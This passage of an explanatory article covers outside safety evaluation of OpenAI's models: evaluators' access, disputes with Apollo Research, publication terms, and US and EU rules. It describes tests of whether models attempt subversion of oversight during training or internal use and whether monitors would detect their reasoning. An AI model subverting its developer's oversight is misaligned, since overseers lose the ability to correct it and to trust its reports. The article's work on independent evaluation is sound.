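Transluce's role is closest to that of an independent reader of OpenAI's own results. This can still be valuable, because a reader can notice that a test suite has no fixtures for some kind of deception. Transluce may also run some of its own evaluations, which could expose a failure that OpenAI's tests miss. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compares it to contract work, though he welcomes it.

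Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's safety claims, because evidence can confirm or refute them. Its four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the developer words a claim, however, an evaluator can test it correctly and still miss what the public wanted to know. For example, the claim that training did not reward subversion may be true of the one training run that Apollo can see but not of the next.

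OpenAI and Apollo Research argued publicly over the scope of that access in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the whole evaluation to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said assessors have access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

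The two accounts contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Chen also describes a single run, so they still disagree only on whether OpenAI will widen the access and whether one run is enough. One run is plainly too little for Apollo's claim about internal use, which concerns models used throughout the company. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

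Assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee it has not approved, and they can't read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

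Staff may also hesitate to tell outside evaluators which tests to run. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two of the three believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees who read about them.

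### What the evaluators may publish

The published terms do not guarantee the release of every result, but they are better than having no published terms. Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that.

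Transluce has similar rights, and will publish a list of the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. However, it may not publish results about OpenAI's unreleased models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including those results, but the public might not learn about a serious problem Transluce finds in an unreleased model.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give companies this time, which is sensible when a finding could help an attacker. But the delay creates a problem for scores, because the developer may fix only the failures that the evaluator reported. The evaluator should then publish the original score as well, and test the repaired system on fixtures that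 the developer has not seen.

### What the accord and the laws require

On 29 September 2026, large American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls on each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator would normally test the system, but a company can also satisfy that wording by having an auditor check its records. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), which also doesn't call for independent fixtures or expected outcomes. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November programme may well meet the accord but does not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access.

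Illinois's SB 315 goes further in that it is a law, and it requires audits from 2028. But an audit requirement does not by itself produce independent tests. An auditor who only has to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan can do so by reading files. She needs new fixtures only if she also has to establish whether the plan's tests would have detected a dangerous model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring outside testing. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, alongside the companies' own evaluations. The code makes exceptions for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and for companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator without success. An outside evaluator could still run a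 test suite that the developer wrote. To get independent expected outcomes as well, a regulator or customer would have to ask who derived them, from which document, and whether that person had seen the developer's answers.
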